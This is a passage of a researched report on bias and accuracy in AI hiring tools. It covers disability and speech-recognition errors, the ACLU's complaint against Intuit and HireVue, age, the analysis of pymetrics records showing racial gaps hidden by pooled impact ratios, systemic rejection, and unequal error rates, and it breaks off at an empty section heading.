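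Autistic applicants can be at a disadvantage in interviews even without AI. In *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers*, employers rated autistic people's answers to ordinary interview questions at 3.41 on average and non-autistic people's at 3.91, a gap of about one standard deviation. If the ratings in each group followed a bell curve and an employer advanced anyone above the average non-autistic score, half of the non-autistic interviewees would pass but only about 15% of the autistic ones. An AI tool trained to imitate such ratings would probably reproduce the gap.

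Applicants have described other obstacles. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of automated interviews, a person with ADHD said they relied on an interviewer's tone and small reactions to stay focused, which a recording doesn't provide. Another applicant had to look at the camera throughout. An autistic applicant believed that software had rejected them because of their eye contact and body language. However, applicants can't see what a tool scores, and HireVue dropped facial analysis from its assessments in 2020. Blind and low-vision job seekers in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) objected most to having no way to reach a person who might consider their application in context.

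### Why group averages work poorly for disability

Kamruzzaman and Kim took their definition of disability from job listings at Meta, Google and Amazon. It includes blindness, celiac disease, depression, missing limbs and past cancer, so a timed game might be impossible for one disabled applicant and no trouble for another.

Suppose 100 disabled applicants play a hiring game that rewards fast responses, and 10 of them have a condition that slows their responses. The tool passes 20% of those 10 and 60% of everyone else. It therefore passes 56 of the 100 disabled applicants (2 + 54), a selection rate of 56%, compared with 60% for other applicants. An audit based on the resulting impact ratio of 0.93 would show no problem, even though people with the condition pass at a third of the rate of everyone else.

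This assumes that every disabled applicant discloses their disability, but many don't. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* reports that neurodivergent applicants often withhold their condition, and Kamruzzaman and Kim's results suggest that they have reason to. If none of the 10 people with the slowing condition disclose it, the recorded selection rate for disabled applicants is 60% and the recorded gap disappears. An auditor who tried to solve this by analyzing each condition separately would have too few people in most groups to reach a conclusion.

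A fair process for race or gender is generally one that treats two people alike, but US disability law also requires reasonable accommodation, meaning a change that lets a particular person compete. One applicant may need captions, and another may need more time or a different test. Because these needs are individual, an employer could learn more from its accommodation requests than from an impact ratio, which compares whole groups. It could check how many people asked for a change, how many got it in time, and how they then performed.

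### From speech to score

When an automated interview tool scores a transcript, it scores any speech-recognition errors as if they were the applicant's own words.

The standard measure is the word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with a correct one:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{substituted words} + \text{deleted words} + \text{inserted words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

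Suppose an applicant says "I managed the accounts for a team of twelve" and the software writes "I damaged the accounts for team of twelve". It has made two errors in nine words, one substitution and one deletion, so the error rate is 22%. The missing "a" is harmless, but "damaged" could ruin the answer. Both errors count equally, so the error rate is only a rough guide to how errors affect a score.

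The best transcription systems now get about 4.4% of words wrong, down from 20% to 30% in 2005, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). The rate is around 2% for text read aloud and 5% to 12% for spontaneous speech, which is closer to an interview. At that rate, a 300-word answer would contain 15 to 36 errors.

A 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues found that several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, about ten times their error rate for other speakers, according to the ACLU's 2025 discrimination complaint against Intuit and HireVue. Newer systems may do better, but good benchmark scores don't guarantee it. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) reports that models such as Whisper, which perform well on standard tests, are not consistently reliable with atypical speech. Developers train most commercial systems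 on fluent speech from people without disabilities.

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020), which found that five commercial systems had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Both rates have probably fallen a great deal since then, but lower rates don't show that the gap has closed.

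Stammered speech can reasonably be transcribed in two ways. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) compares a verbatim transcript, which keeps every repeated fragment, with an intended one, which records only the words the speaker meant. An interview tool needs the intended version. By that standard, 112 of 280 errors in transcripts of stammered speech were insertions, or extra words. Stretched sounds caused the fewest errors, apparently because the word remains recognizable.

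Employers can't rely on ordinary hesitation to identify applicants at risk of transcription errors. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (2026) analyzed 13 speakers and found that software correctly transcribed only 30% to 56% of interrupted or repeated words, but the speaker who hesitated most had a roughly average number of errors overall.

### How much do transcription errors cost an applicant?

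The evidence that a bad transcript leads to a worse evaluation is indirect. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) tested viewers of a talk, not recruiters. They watched versions with and without subtitle errors. The errors lowered their ratings of both the speaker and the content, while the speaker's accent had no detectable effect of its own. An earlier study found no effect from subtitle errors, but it controlled less carefully for the speaker's appearance and delivery.

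Language models also react to wording that has little to do with an answer's substance. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) asked models to act as hiring managers and score interview answers. Every model penalized hedging, such as starting a sentence with "I think". About half showed no significant bias against answers with markers of an accent. Models might also penalize a transcript full of inserted words for seeming hesitant, but the study tested written answers, not faulty transcripts.

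A vendor could directly measure how many points each speaker loses because of speech recognition. A person and the software would transcribe the same recorded answers, and the vendor would score both transcripts. It could then compare the difference in scores by accent, dialect or disability.

Correct transcription wouldn't remove bias against dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in standardized American English without stating the writer's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The study used models that are now old and asked them to guess a suitable occupation from a short text, so it doesn't measure how a current tool would score a full interview. Still, a more accurate transcript could preserve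 a dialect cue that transcription errors would have garbled.

Some newer systems skip the transcript and process the audio itself. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) asked such models for advice using different accents and had another model compare the answers. Speakers with Eastern European accents received the better answer in only 31.6% of comparisons, the lowest share of any accent. The models were equally polite to all speakers, but their advice differed in usefulness. However, when the judge picked the best and worst answers from larger sets, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. The experiment tested advice rather than hiring, but it suggests that accent can affect a model's output even without transcription errors.

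### A Deaf applicant's interview at Intuit

These problems can combine, as in a complaint the ACLU filed on March 19, 2025, with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC against the software company Intuit and its interview vendor, HireVue. The applicant, identified as D.K. in the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), is a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent.

According to the complaint, D.K. had worked for Intuit every tax season since late 2019 and earned a bonus each year. Intuit used software to check whether its staff followed a script on customer calls, and the software got her words wrong so often that it reported her as departing from the script. When she raised the problem, her supervisors said there was no way to make the measurement more accurate. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat rather than fixing the software. It later promoted her to a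 position supporting about 400 colleagues.

In spring 2024 D.K. applied for a seasonal manager job at Intuit, which invited her to a HireVue video interview. She asked for live captions typed by a person. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but she found no such option and relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes. The assessment took about three hours and included around a dozen video questions. Intuit rejected her in August. In September she received an email with advice to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

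Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that the complaint rests on a wrong assumption because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If HireVue is right that no AI scored the interview, then transcription errors did not lower D.K.'s score. But she would still have had difficulty understanding the questions, because that came from the captions. The feedback email is weak evidence either way. D.K. believed HireVue's automated analysis had produced it, partly because the wording was generic, but generic advice about concise answers could also have gone to hearing applicants. Comparing her email with theirs would help settle this.

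As of December 2026, no decision or settlement appears to be public. Bussing explains in *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* that outsiders can see little of the case because an administrative agency is handling it, and predicts a settlement. Public Justice, a legal organization that also represents D.K., lists no outcome on its case page. If the case settles, the public might never learn whether AI scored the interview.

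### Older applicants

A tool can infer age from graduation years, long work histories and outdated software skills, even without a date of birth. A limit on years of experience can also exclude older people without mentioning age. Age is one basis of the claims against Workday, a large vendor of HR software.

Age is hard to test because it is tied to experience. The profiles in Bone and colleagues' experiment, for example, include graduation years such as 1996 and 1999. A tester who changes the year has to keep the rest of the résumé plausible. Suppose two applicants each list ten years of work up to 2026, but one graduated in 2014 and the other in 1990. The older applicant's résumé has 26 unexplained years. Filling them with jobs would give that applicant much more experience than the younger one. Either way, a difference in scores might be due to the gap or the extra experience rather than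 age. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search discarded an age test for the same reason.

Opinion questions avoid this problem. *BiasLab* had ten models rate their agreement with the statement that organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and then with the reverse. The combined scores for nine models favored older workers, although the effects were generally smaller than on other topics. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, rejected both statements, so a combined score that favors older workers doesn't always mean that the model endorsed hiring them. As with career gaps, a model's stated opinion about a group may not predict how it scores an applicant from that group.

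Age may also affect men and women differently. *BiasLab* cites research in which ChatGPT rated older men as more qualified and presented women as younger and less experienced. An employer that used a model to draft or polish résumés could introduce an age difference that wasn't in the applicants' information. A second model that rewarded experience would then score the women lower. If a test averaged the results for men and women, the model might appear to favor older applicants in general.

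Evidence on work experience alone suggests that AI hiring tools could either help or hurt older applicants. Wang and colleagues found that post-training greatly increased the weight that models gave to every qualification, including years of work, which should help older applicants. But their résumés listed at most four jobs, so the study doesn't represent people with long and varied careers. Nghiem and colleagues found that summaries were less stable for résumés with more jobs. Older applicants have usually held more jobs, so they may face more arbitrary results even if their average score is no lower. A direct test would need complete, realistic careers that differ in length but are equally relevant to the job.

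### Groups at the edge of the evidence

Hiring experiments have barely covered non-binary and transgender applicants. Wang and colleagues and Keita and colleagues used two genders, so their results don't apply to non-binary applicants. Kamruzzaman and Kim let candidates decline to state a gender, but declining isn't the same as being non-binary. Kline, Rose and Walters's result for gender-neutral pronouns is more relevant, but it concerns human employers and is an average across firms. None of these studies tests what happens when a transgender applicant's references or certificates carry a former name, a mismatch that could cause errors in software that matches records.

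Keita and colleagues' audit showed that models often fail to recognize Native American profiles, so even a finding of equal treatment may mean little for Indigenous applicants. The *Complaint of Discrimination* in D.K.'s case also alleges, citing research on dialects, that speech recognition performs worse for speakers of Native American English. It gives no error rate for these speakers and no evidence that separates the effect of D.K.'s dialect from that of her deaf accent.

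Researchers have studied caste somewhat more. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with protected castes and other surnames, while *ABLEIST* found more harmful language about disabled candidates from marginalized castes. A surname can be an ambiguous sign of caste, so the results may differ partly because one test indicated caste more clearly than the other.

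Foreign qualifications are harder to study with these designs. Wang and colleagues' résumés gave a field of study and dates, and every candidate declared the same right to work. Karvonen and Marks compared only American colleges. A tool might undervalue an engineering degree from Manila because its training data included few graduates from there, or because it can't match the degree's title to the one in the job description. To test for this, researchers would need pairs of degrees that credential evaluators consider equivalent.

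## What did records from a tool in real use show?

Records from one widely used screening tool show large gaps between racial groups in some jobs, even though the overall averages look acceptable. The vendor, pymetrics, scores applicants on how they play short games. In about one in ten of the positions that Bommasani and colleagues could assess, the tool recommended Black applicants so much less often than another group that the result counts as adverse impact. It also rejected some people for every position they applied for. This happened more often than chance would predict, though the employers' use of the same vendor may not be the only reason.

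The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion, and the jobs ranged from warehouse labor to director roles. pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from a draft but not change or veto the findings.

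### How pymetrics trained a model and tested it for bias

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports an audit that pymetrics paid for and gives the most detailed account of the method. The company built each model with game data from three sets of people, including an "in group" and an "out group". The in group was usually 50 to 100 of the client's current employees who performed well in the job. The out group was a sample of past players chosen to resemble the likely applicants. pymetrics trained a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, to tell the two apart. The version that Wilson and colleagues examined used 64 measurements from the games and no information about race or sex.

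The third set, the "bias group", typically contained more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. pymetrics did not train the model on these players, but ran the trained model on their games and calculated the impact ratio for the group that passed least often. If the ratio was below 0.8, the company searched for a different combination of game measurements. If no combination was both fair and accurate enough, it did not release a model.

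pymetrics also told the auditors that it rechecked models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed. So this was a vendor that took the four-fifths rule seriously and had built its training process around it.

### Similar averages, unequal jobs

Bommasani and colleagues first tested all the applications together and found no adverse impact. They then ran the same test on each position separately, because US guidelines are meant for judging one employer's hiring for one job. The table shows both results for applicants who had stated their race. A "flagged" position showed adverse impact on the group in that row.

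| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions flagged, of those assessed | Share of group's applications that went to flagged positions | Share of group's applicants who applied to a flagged position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
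| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The pooled impact ratio is 0.90 (52.5/58.3) for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants, both of which pass. Averaging the ratios of the separate positions gives 0.84 for Black applicants, which also passes.

The flagged positions drew an average of about 490 applications each from Black people, roughly three times as many as the other assessed positions. This is partly because a gap is more likely to be statistically significant when many people apply. About a quarter of the flagged positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications from Black people.

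If the tool had recommended Black applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. The figure for Asian applicants is 29,320, which is higher because far more Asian people applied. Dividing each figure by that group's applications to the flagged positions gives an average gap of about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants. These gaps are very large, but probably somewhat exaggerated because the calculation includes only positions with extreme results.

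The tool's adverse impact also varied by type of job. It affected Black applicants in 17% of the assessed computer and mathematical positions, 14% of those in business and finance, and 3% of those in sales. Pooling positions usually hid the adverse impact, even within a single occupational group. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the pooled ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8, but this result is based on ten positions at most.

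Gender gaps were much rarer, with seventeen positions showing adverse impact on women and one on men. When Bommasani and colleagues divided applicants by both race and sex, the flagged positions received 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Comparing more groups could itself raise these percentages, because the highest selection rate tends to rise with the number of groups, which lowers the other groups' impact ratios. The figures therefore don't necessarily mean that the tool treated Black women especially badly.

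### Applicants or applications?

Several summaries of the study report the share of applications as the share of applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the tool discriminated against their group, and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) repeats the figure. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%. HR Dive gives both figures correctly.

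The two numbers differ because some people apply more than once. If someone applies to three positions and one of those positions is flagged, only one of their three applications counts as affected, but the person counts as an affected applicant.

The 11,513 missing recommendations are a better measure of the harm than the two earlier percentages. They amount to about 7% of all applications from Black people. The earlier percentages aren't rejection rates, because many Black applicants to the flagged positions still got a recommendation. Some of those who didn't would also have missed out under equal selection rates.

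### How an average hides a gap

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs, one in a warehouse and one in finance:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 for white applicants |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

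The tool has an adverse impact on white applicants for the warehouse job and on Black applicants for the finance job, but the pooled figures show no difference between the two groups. A Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing when the tool favors other Black applicants for the warehouse job, and the finance job may well pay more.

Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, gave a similar example in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, and called it "roughly the pattern we found". The published numbers suggest a milder pattern, because only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. Complete reversals like the one in the table must therefore have been rare.

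Pooling jobs can also hide a gap by diluting it. Suppose a tool screens applicants for ten jobs of equal size. For nine of them, it passes 58% of both Black and white applicants. For the tenth, it passes 58% of white applicants but only 29% of Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio is 0.95, even though no job favors Black applicants to offset the gap.

The records contain signs of both effects. The flagged positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications, so a 29-point gap there would lower Black applicants' pooled selection rate by about 7.5 points. But the pooled gap between Black and white applicants is only 5.8 points, so something in the other positions must have partly offset the gap in the flagged ones. The tool may have slightly favored Black applicants in those other positions, or Black applicants may have applied more often to positions where most people passed. The difference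 is also partly explained by the fact that white applicants were not always the most selected group in a position.

### Why did earlier checks find no problem?

pymetrics had published its own analysis of 60 models that 26 employers used to screen about 400,000 candidates in 2019 and 2020. Among the models with enough Black candidates, the impact ratio for Black compared with white candidates averaged 0.93. The company's researchers calculated a ratio for each model before averaging, which is better than pooling everybody, but the average still hides the models with low ratios.

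The same analysis gave an early sign of what Bommasani and colleagues later found. The standard deviation of the ratios was 0.10, so a ratio of 0.80 was only 1.3 standard deviations below the average. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have fallen below 0.80. This estimate is rough and ignores statistical significance, but the spread was a reason to look at individual models as well as the average.

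In summer 2020, Wilson and colleagues examined the code for seven completed models, and had the underlying data for one of them. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for each race and sex. They then tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated employee data, and failed. A careless or dishonest data scientist could in principle have skipped the checks, but company policy required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

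Pymetrics paid for the audit and employed four of its eight authors, which are obvious reasons for suspicion. But the company gave the money as a grant to the auditors' university before seeing the results, and the auditors kept the right to publish unfavorable findings. The audit's narrow scope probably mattered more. Wilson and colleagues had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They also didn't check whether the games predicted job performance, or how well pymetrics retested its models on real applicants.

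The audit and the later records are compatible because the audit established that a model had to pass the four-fifths rule on the bias group, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened when real people applied. Wilson and colleagues had warned that the bias group might not resemble the applicants for a given job, because it contained only people who had applied to earlier pymetrics clients and had answered an optional survey about race and sex.

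Another possible reason is that pymetrics trained its models to meet the rule. Raghavan and Kim (2024) point out that courts use such tests to decide whether an existing practice deserves scrutiny, while developers use them as a target when building a model. A developer who picks the most accurate model with a ratio above 0.8 has no strong reason to prefer a ratio of 0.95 to one of 0.82. A model that passes at 0.82 can easily fall below 0.8 when the real applicants differ a little from the test group.

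That might explain ratios slightly below 0.8, but gaps averaging 25 to 29 points seem too large. Changes that pymetrics made for particular clients might also have contributed, since one of the seven audited models had a heavily modified testing process. Retesting should have caught the worst cases. The published results don't show whether it missed them, came too late, or led pymetrics to replace some of the models during the period.

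### What could cause the gaps?

Dan Jurafsky, a co-author of the study, told Stanford University that the researchers don't know what causes the disparities. Applicants didn't enter a name, college or list of hobbies in the games, so these usual proxies can't be responsible.

The games themselves are one possible source. Bana suggested to Smith that some playing styles act as proxies for race. One game measures tolerance for risk by having players pop balloons, and a person who has lived in poverty may reasonably be more cautious than someone who hasn't. Wilson and colleagues had already compared each pair of racial groups on each of the 64 game measurements and found significant differences in between 17.5% and 33.4% of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test.

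Bana also suggests that the choice of employees who serve as examples may matter. If a client's best analysts are mostly white and Asian, a model trained to find people who play like them may pass over Black applicants who would do the job equally well. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no data on the makeup of these example groups. Wilson and colleagues' experiments with manipulated employee data are slight evidence against it, because the bias check either corrected or blocked the resulting models, at least for people like those in the bias group.

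Bana also stressed that the paper contains no causal evidence, so Stanford HAI goes beyond the study when it describes the tools as increasing racial bias. Showing an increase would require knowing how the same people would have fared with human recruiters or a different test. The nearest comparison is Kline and colleagues' field experiment, which found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of jobs. But that study measured the effect of a name on otherwise similar résumés, while the pymetrics figure of 10.6% measures differences in results between real groups of people, so comparing the two percentages can't show whether software or human recruiters are more biased.

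### Rejected everywhere

When many employers use one vendor, a person can be rejected repeatedly because of the same test without knowing it. The vendor pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any other position within 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache or a poor internet connection would be assessed on that result by every pymetrics client they applied to in that period.

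Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models that more than one company used, resulting in 142 pairs of employers that shared a model. An applicant rejected by one employer in a pair was certain to get the same score from the other. Few people applied to both, so most repeated rejections came from different models using the same game data.

Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when the tool doesn't recommend a person for any of the positions they applied to. Some of this would happen by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers calculated a baseline that treats every decision as independent. If $s_j$ is the selection rate for position $j$, a randomly chosen applicant has a probability of $1-s_j$ of being rejected there. Multiplying these probabilities for all the positions that a person applied to, then averaging over the $N$ people who made the same number of applications,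 gives

$$\text{baseline} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{j \in J_i}(1-s_j)$$

where $J_i$ is the set of positions that person $i$ applied to.

Suppose two employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both. If the employers use the same model and cut-off, 40% will be rejected by both. If they use different models that weigh the same games in similar ways, the figure will be between 16% and 40%.

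In the pymetrics records, people were rejected from every position they applied to more often than would be expected if the positions had rejected applicants independently. This was true for every number of applications. Of the people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The figure would have been about 3% if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the records. The study's baseline is more precise than this estimate because it uses each position's actual rejection rate.

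The study's most quoted figure on repeated rejection is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the figure represents about 21 people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, or about 3,600 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one pymetrics position during the four years. The researchers also counted positions rather than employers, so one company may have rejected some of these people several times.

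### Is the shared vendor to blame?

To see whether repeated rejection is also common without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed data from Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious applicants, treating résumés with the same name and personal characteristics as one applicant. Across all numbers of applications, the differences between the baseline's predictions and the actual results were no larger than chance would produce. For example, the baseline predicted that 33.3% of applicants with four applications would get no callback, and 28.9% got none. For those with ten applications, it predicted 6.4%, and the actual figure was 3.2%.

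The raw rates can't be compared with those from pymetrics, because a callback is much harder to get than a recommendation from the games. Each set of results should instead be compared with its own baseline, and only the pymetrics results exceed theirs. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the extra rejections may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

There is another explanation, however. Kline and colleagues invented their applicants and designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, and those differences follow them from one employer to the next. Suppose that every employer decides independently, but half of all applicants are weaker and fail 60% of the time, while the other half fail 20% of the time. The average rejection rate is 40%, so the baseline for four applications is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The real rate of rejection everywhere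 is

$$\frac{0.6^4 + 0.2^4}{2} = \frac{0.1296+0.0016}{2} \approx 6.6\%$$

This is two and a half times the baseline, even with no shared vendor. The field experiment had little of this variation, so although its results fit its baseline well, that doesn't show that results for real people applying to unconnected employers would also fit their baseline.

The reuse of game results must still account for some of the repeated rejections. If each employer tested applicants separately, a bad day would hurt an applicant's chances with only one employer, and the next would see a fresh result. But these records don't show how much of the excess comes from reused results and how much from differences between applicants that any sensible employer would notice. A stronger test would follow the same real people through tools from several vendors and compare how often two tools from the same vendor agree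 with how often two tools from different vendors agree.

### Twenty-five applications instead of ten

People rejected everywhere they applied may simply have applied for unsuitable jobs. Because a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, Bommasani and colleagues could check what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They chose 1,000 applicants at random, asked pymetrics to score them with 495 models, and received results for 939 of the applicants.

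None of the 939 people failed every model. Even the person with the fewest recommendations got 52, about 11% of the total. A person who failed everywhere they applied could therefore, in principle, have passed somewhere else.

Since nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers also tried a more realistic version, giving each person a smaller set of models to choose from. The set contained the models that had assessed that person, plus any model that had assessed someone else who shared one of those models. If a person had applied for a bank analyst job, the set would include the models for other jobs that applicants for that position had tried. The average set contained 145 models, compared with the average of 1.23 that had actually assessed each person.

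The researchers then drew models at random from each person's set and counted how often all of them rejected the person. It took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

Only 19 of the 3.4 million applicants made 20 or more applications to pymetrics positions. Most applicants would also have applied to employers that used other tools, so the simulation doesn't show that a person needs 25 applications to get past screening in the labor market as a whole. It mainly shows that applications to several clients of the same vendor help less than they appear to. An applicant usually can't tell which employers share a vendor until the same games appear on the screen. Even a recommended applicant only joins a pool of candidates whose applications a recruiter might read.

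Depending on one vendor also creates risks for employers. Kathleen Creel, another of the study's authors, said that a dominant vendor's "quirks or shortfalls can be present across that entire sector" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). An outage at a company the size of HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers at once.

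### Old records, games and unknown hires

These records are the best available evidence from a tool in use, but they end in December 2022, and the models may have changed since then. Harver, which acquired pymetrics in August 2022, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment. The pymetrics models also screened people by their behavior in games, whereas many newer tools use language models to read résumés and could have entirely different biases. The problem with averages applies to both kinds of tool, because any vendor can pool results from jobs in which groups fare differently.

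Most applicants who gave a country lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city. A test based on US law and US racial categories is still useful for finding gaps, but some flagged positions may not have been subject to that law.

Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say whether the people rejected everywhere would have been good employees, or whether a different model could have picked equally good candidates with smaller racial gaps. The second question matters legally because adverse impact can justify an investigation but doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

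The records also end at the tool's recommendation, so the researchers don't know whom the employers interviewed or hired, or what other tools and tests they used. Treating "do not recommend" as a rejection is reasonable for a job with thousands of applicants, but less so for one with few applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. If recruiters at some pymetrics clients also chose people from the bottom half, they may have recovered some of the missing applications, or widened the gap by choosing mostly white applicants.

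## Does accuracy differ between groups, and do human reviewers correct the errors?

A hiring tool can select two groups at the same rate and still make many more mistakes about one. Employers rarely notice, because they don't find out how the people they rejected would have performed. In several field studies, software chose or scored applicants better than recruiters did, and it often favored more women and minorities. But hardly any of this research checked whether the software was equally accurate for every group. Human reviewers often follow a tool's recommendations, and if they see only the applicants it recommends, they can't correct its decisions to reject good ones.

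### Equal selection, unequal mistakes

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom are qualified, and a tool recommends 50 people from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified, recommended | 45 | 30 |
| Unqualified, recommended | 5 | 20 |
| Qualified, rejected | 5 | 20 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 45 | 30 |

The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the tool recommends 90% of the qualified people in group A and only 60% of those in group B, so a qualified member of group B is four times as likely to be passed over. The totals match only because the tool also recommends 20 unqualified people from group B.

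This can happen when scores are noisier for one group than for another. If speech-recognition errors garble the answers of applicants with a certain accent, for example, strong and weak candidates from that group will be harder to tell apart, even if the group's average score stays the same.

Researchers call the standard that this tool violates equal opportunity. It requires that qualified people have the same chance whichever group they belong to:

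$$P(\text{recommended} \mid \text{qualified, group A}) = P(\text{recommended} \mid \text{qualified, group B})$$

Equal opportunity can conflict with equal selection rates. If 50 members of group A but only 30 members of group B were qualified, a tool that never made a mistake would have an impact ratio of 0.6. An employer can't infer one measure from the other, so it has to check both.

### Why employers don't see the errors

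Suppose the employer in the first example hires all 100 recommended people. It will find that 45 of the 50 from group A do well, but only 30 of the 50 from group B. A manager could easily conclude that people in group B are less capable, when the two groups are equally qualified and the tool is worse at judging group B.

The employer can't calculate the 90% and 60% figures, because that requires knowing how many of the rejected applicants were qualified. If all 50 people the tool rejected from group B had been unqualified, the tool would have found every qualified person in that group, and the employer's records would be the same. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

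Performance ratings can mislead too. Group B's 30 recorded successes among 50 hires could also occur if the tool is equally accurate for both groups but a supervisor overlooks a third of group B's 45 good workers. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, cites a reanalysis of data from a study of age discrimination in hiring. After the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data, models that had looked unbiased on the usual measures showed a 10% disparity, and in some conditions the measured discrimination reversed direction.

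### Résumés with a known right answer

When outcomes are missing, researchers can test accuracy on invented candidates whose order of merit is clear. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues had language models write résumés that met exactly the required qualifications in 186 job descriptions. They removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added one to three preferred ones to make a stronger candidate. They gave the résumés in pairs to nine models, which could choose one or decline to choose.

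The table shows how often five of the models chose the better candidate. A range means the result depended on which of two models wrote the résumés.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

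For the median model, 93% of errors were failures to choose between the two candidates, which are fairly harmless if a person then looks at both. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception and mostly erred by choosing the weaker candidate.

Castleman and colleagues also compared the errors by race and gender, which few studies of language models do. When one candidate was better qualified, the models overrated the weaker one at similar rates for Black and white men and women. This result is reassuring, but it covers only four groups and only comparisons where it was easy to tell who was better qualified.

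The models treated groups less evenly when candidates were equally qualified. When résumés stated race or gender openly, for instance through an award from a professional association, the models wrongly preferred white men 14% of the time and the other groups 24% of the time on average. When the models had to choose a candidate, GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the models would do on real applications. The models chose the better candidate about 9 percentage points less often, on average, when tested on anonymized real résumés from an online forum. Newer and larger models generally did better, so the gap may be smaller for current ones.

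### Neutral because it can't judge

A tool can also pass a bias test because it scores nearly everyone alike. In 2025, Webster tested the free versions of eight AI platforms on résumés for a finance director, an HR manager and a senior fraud-prevention executive. Each résumé appeared under 18 names associated with Black, Hispanic or white men and women, and once without a name. Grok 3 seemed unbiased on two of the three jobs because its average scores for every group matched its scores for the nameless version.

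Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs. For the HR job, ChatGPT's GPT-4o scored the HR manager 83, the fraud candidate 61 and the finance candidate 24. Grok 3 scored them 92, 92 and 89, so all three would pass at any cut-off below 89.

Another test used the résumé of a service worker with no experience relevant to the finance job. Grok 3 gave a well-written version 15 points, but gave 92 to a version stuffed with finance terms in nonsensical contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok's scores therefore did depend on the résumé, but mostly on its vocabulary. GPT-4o gave both versions low scores.

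These results come from very few résumés and from models that now have successors, so they are little help in deciding which product to buy. But they suggest that any bias audit could easily include submitting a few plainly unsuitable résumés to check that the tool rejects them.

### A vendor's test on real applicants

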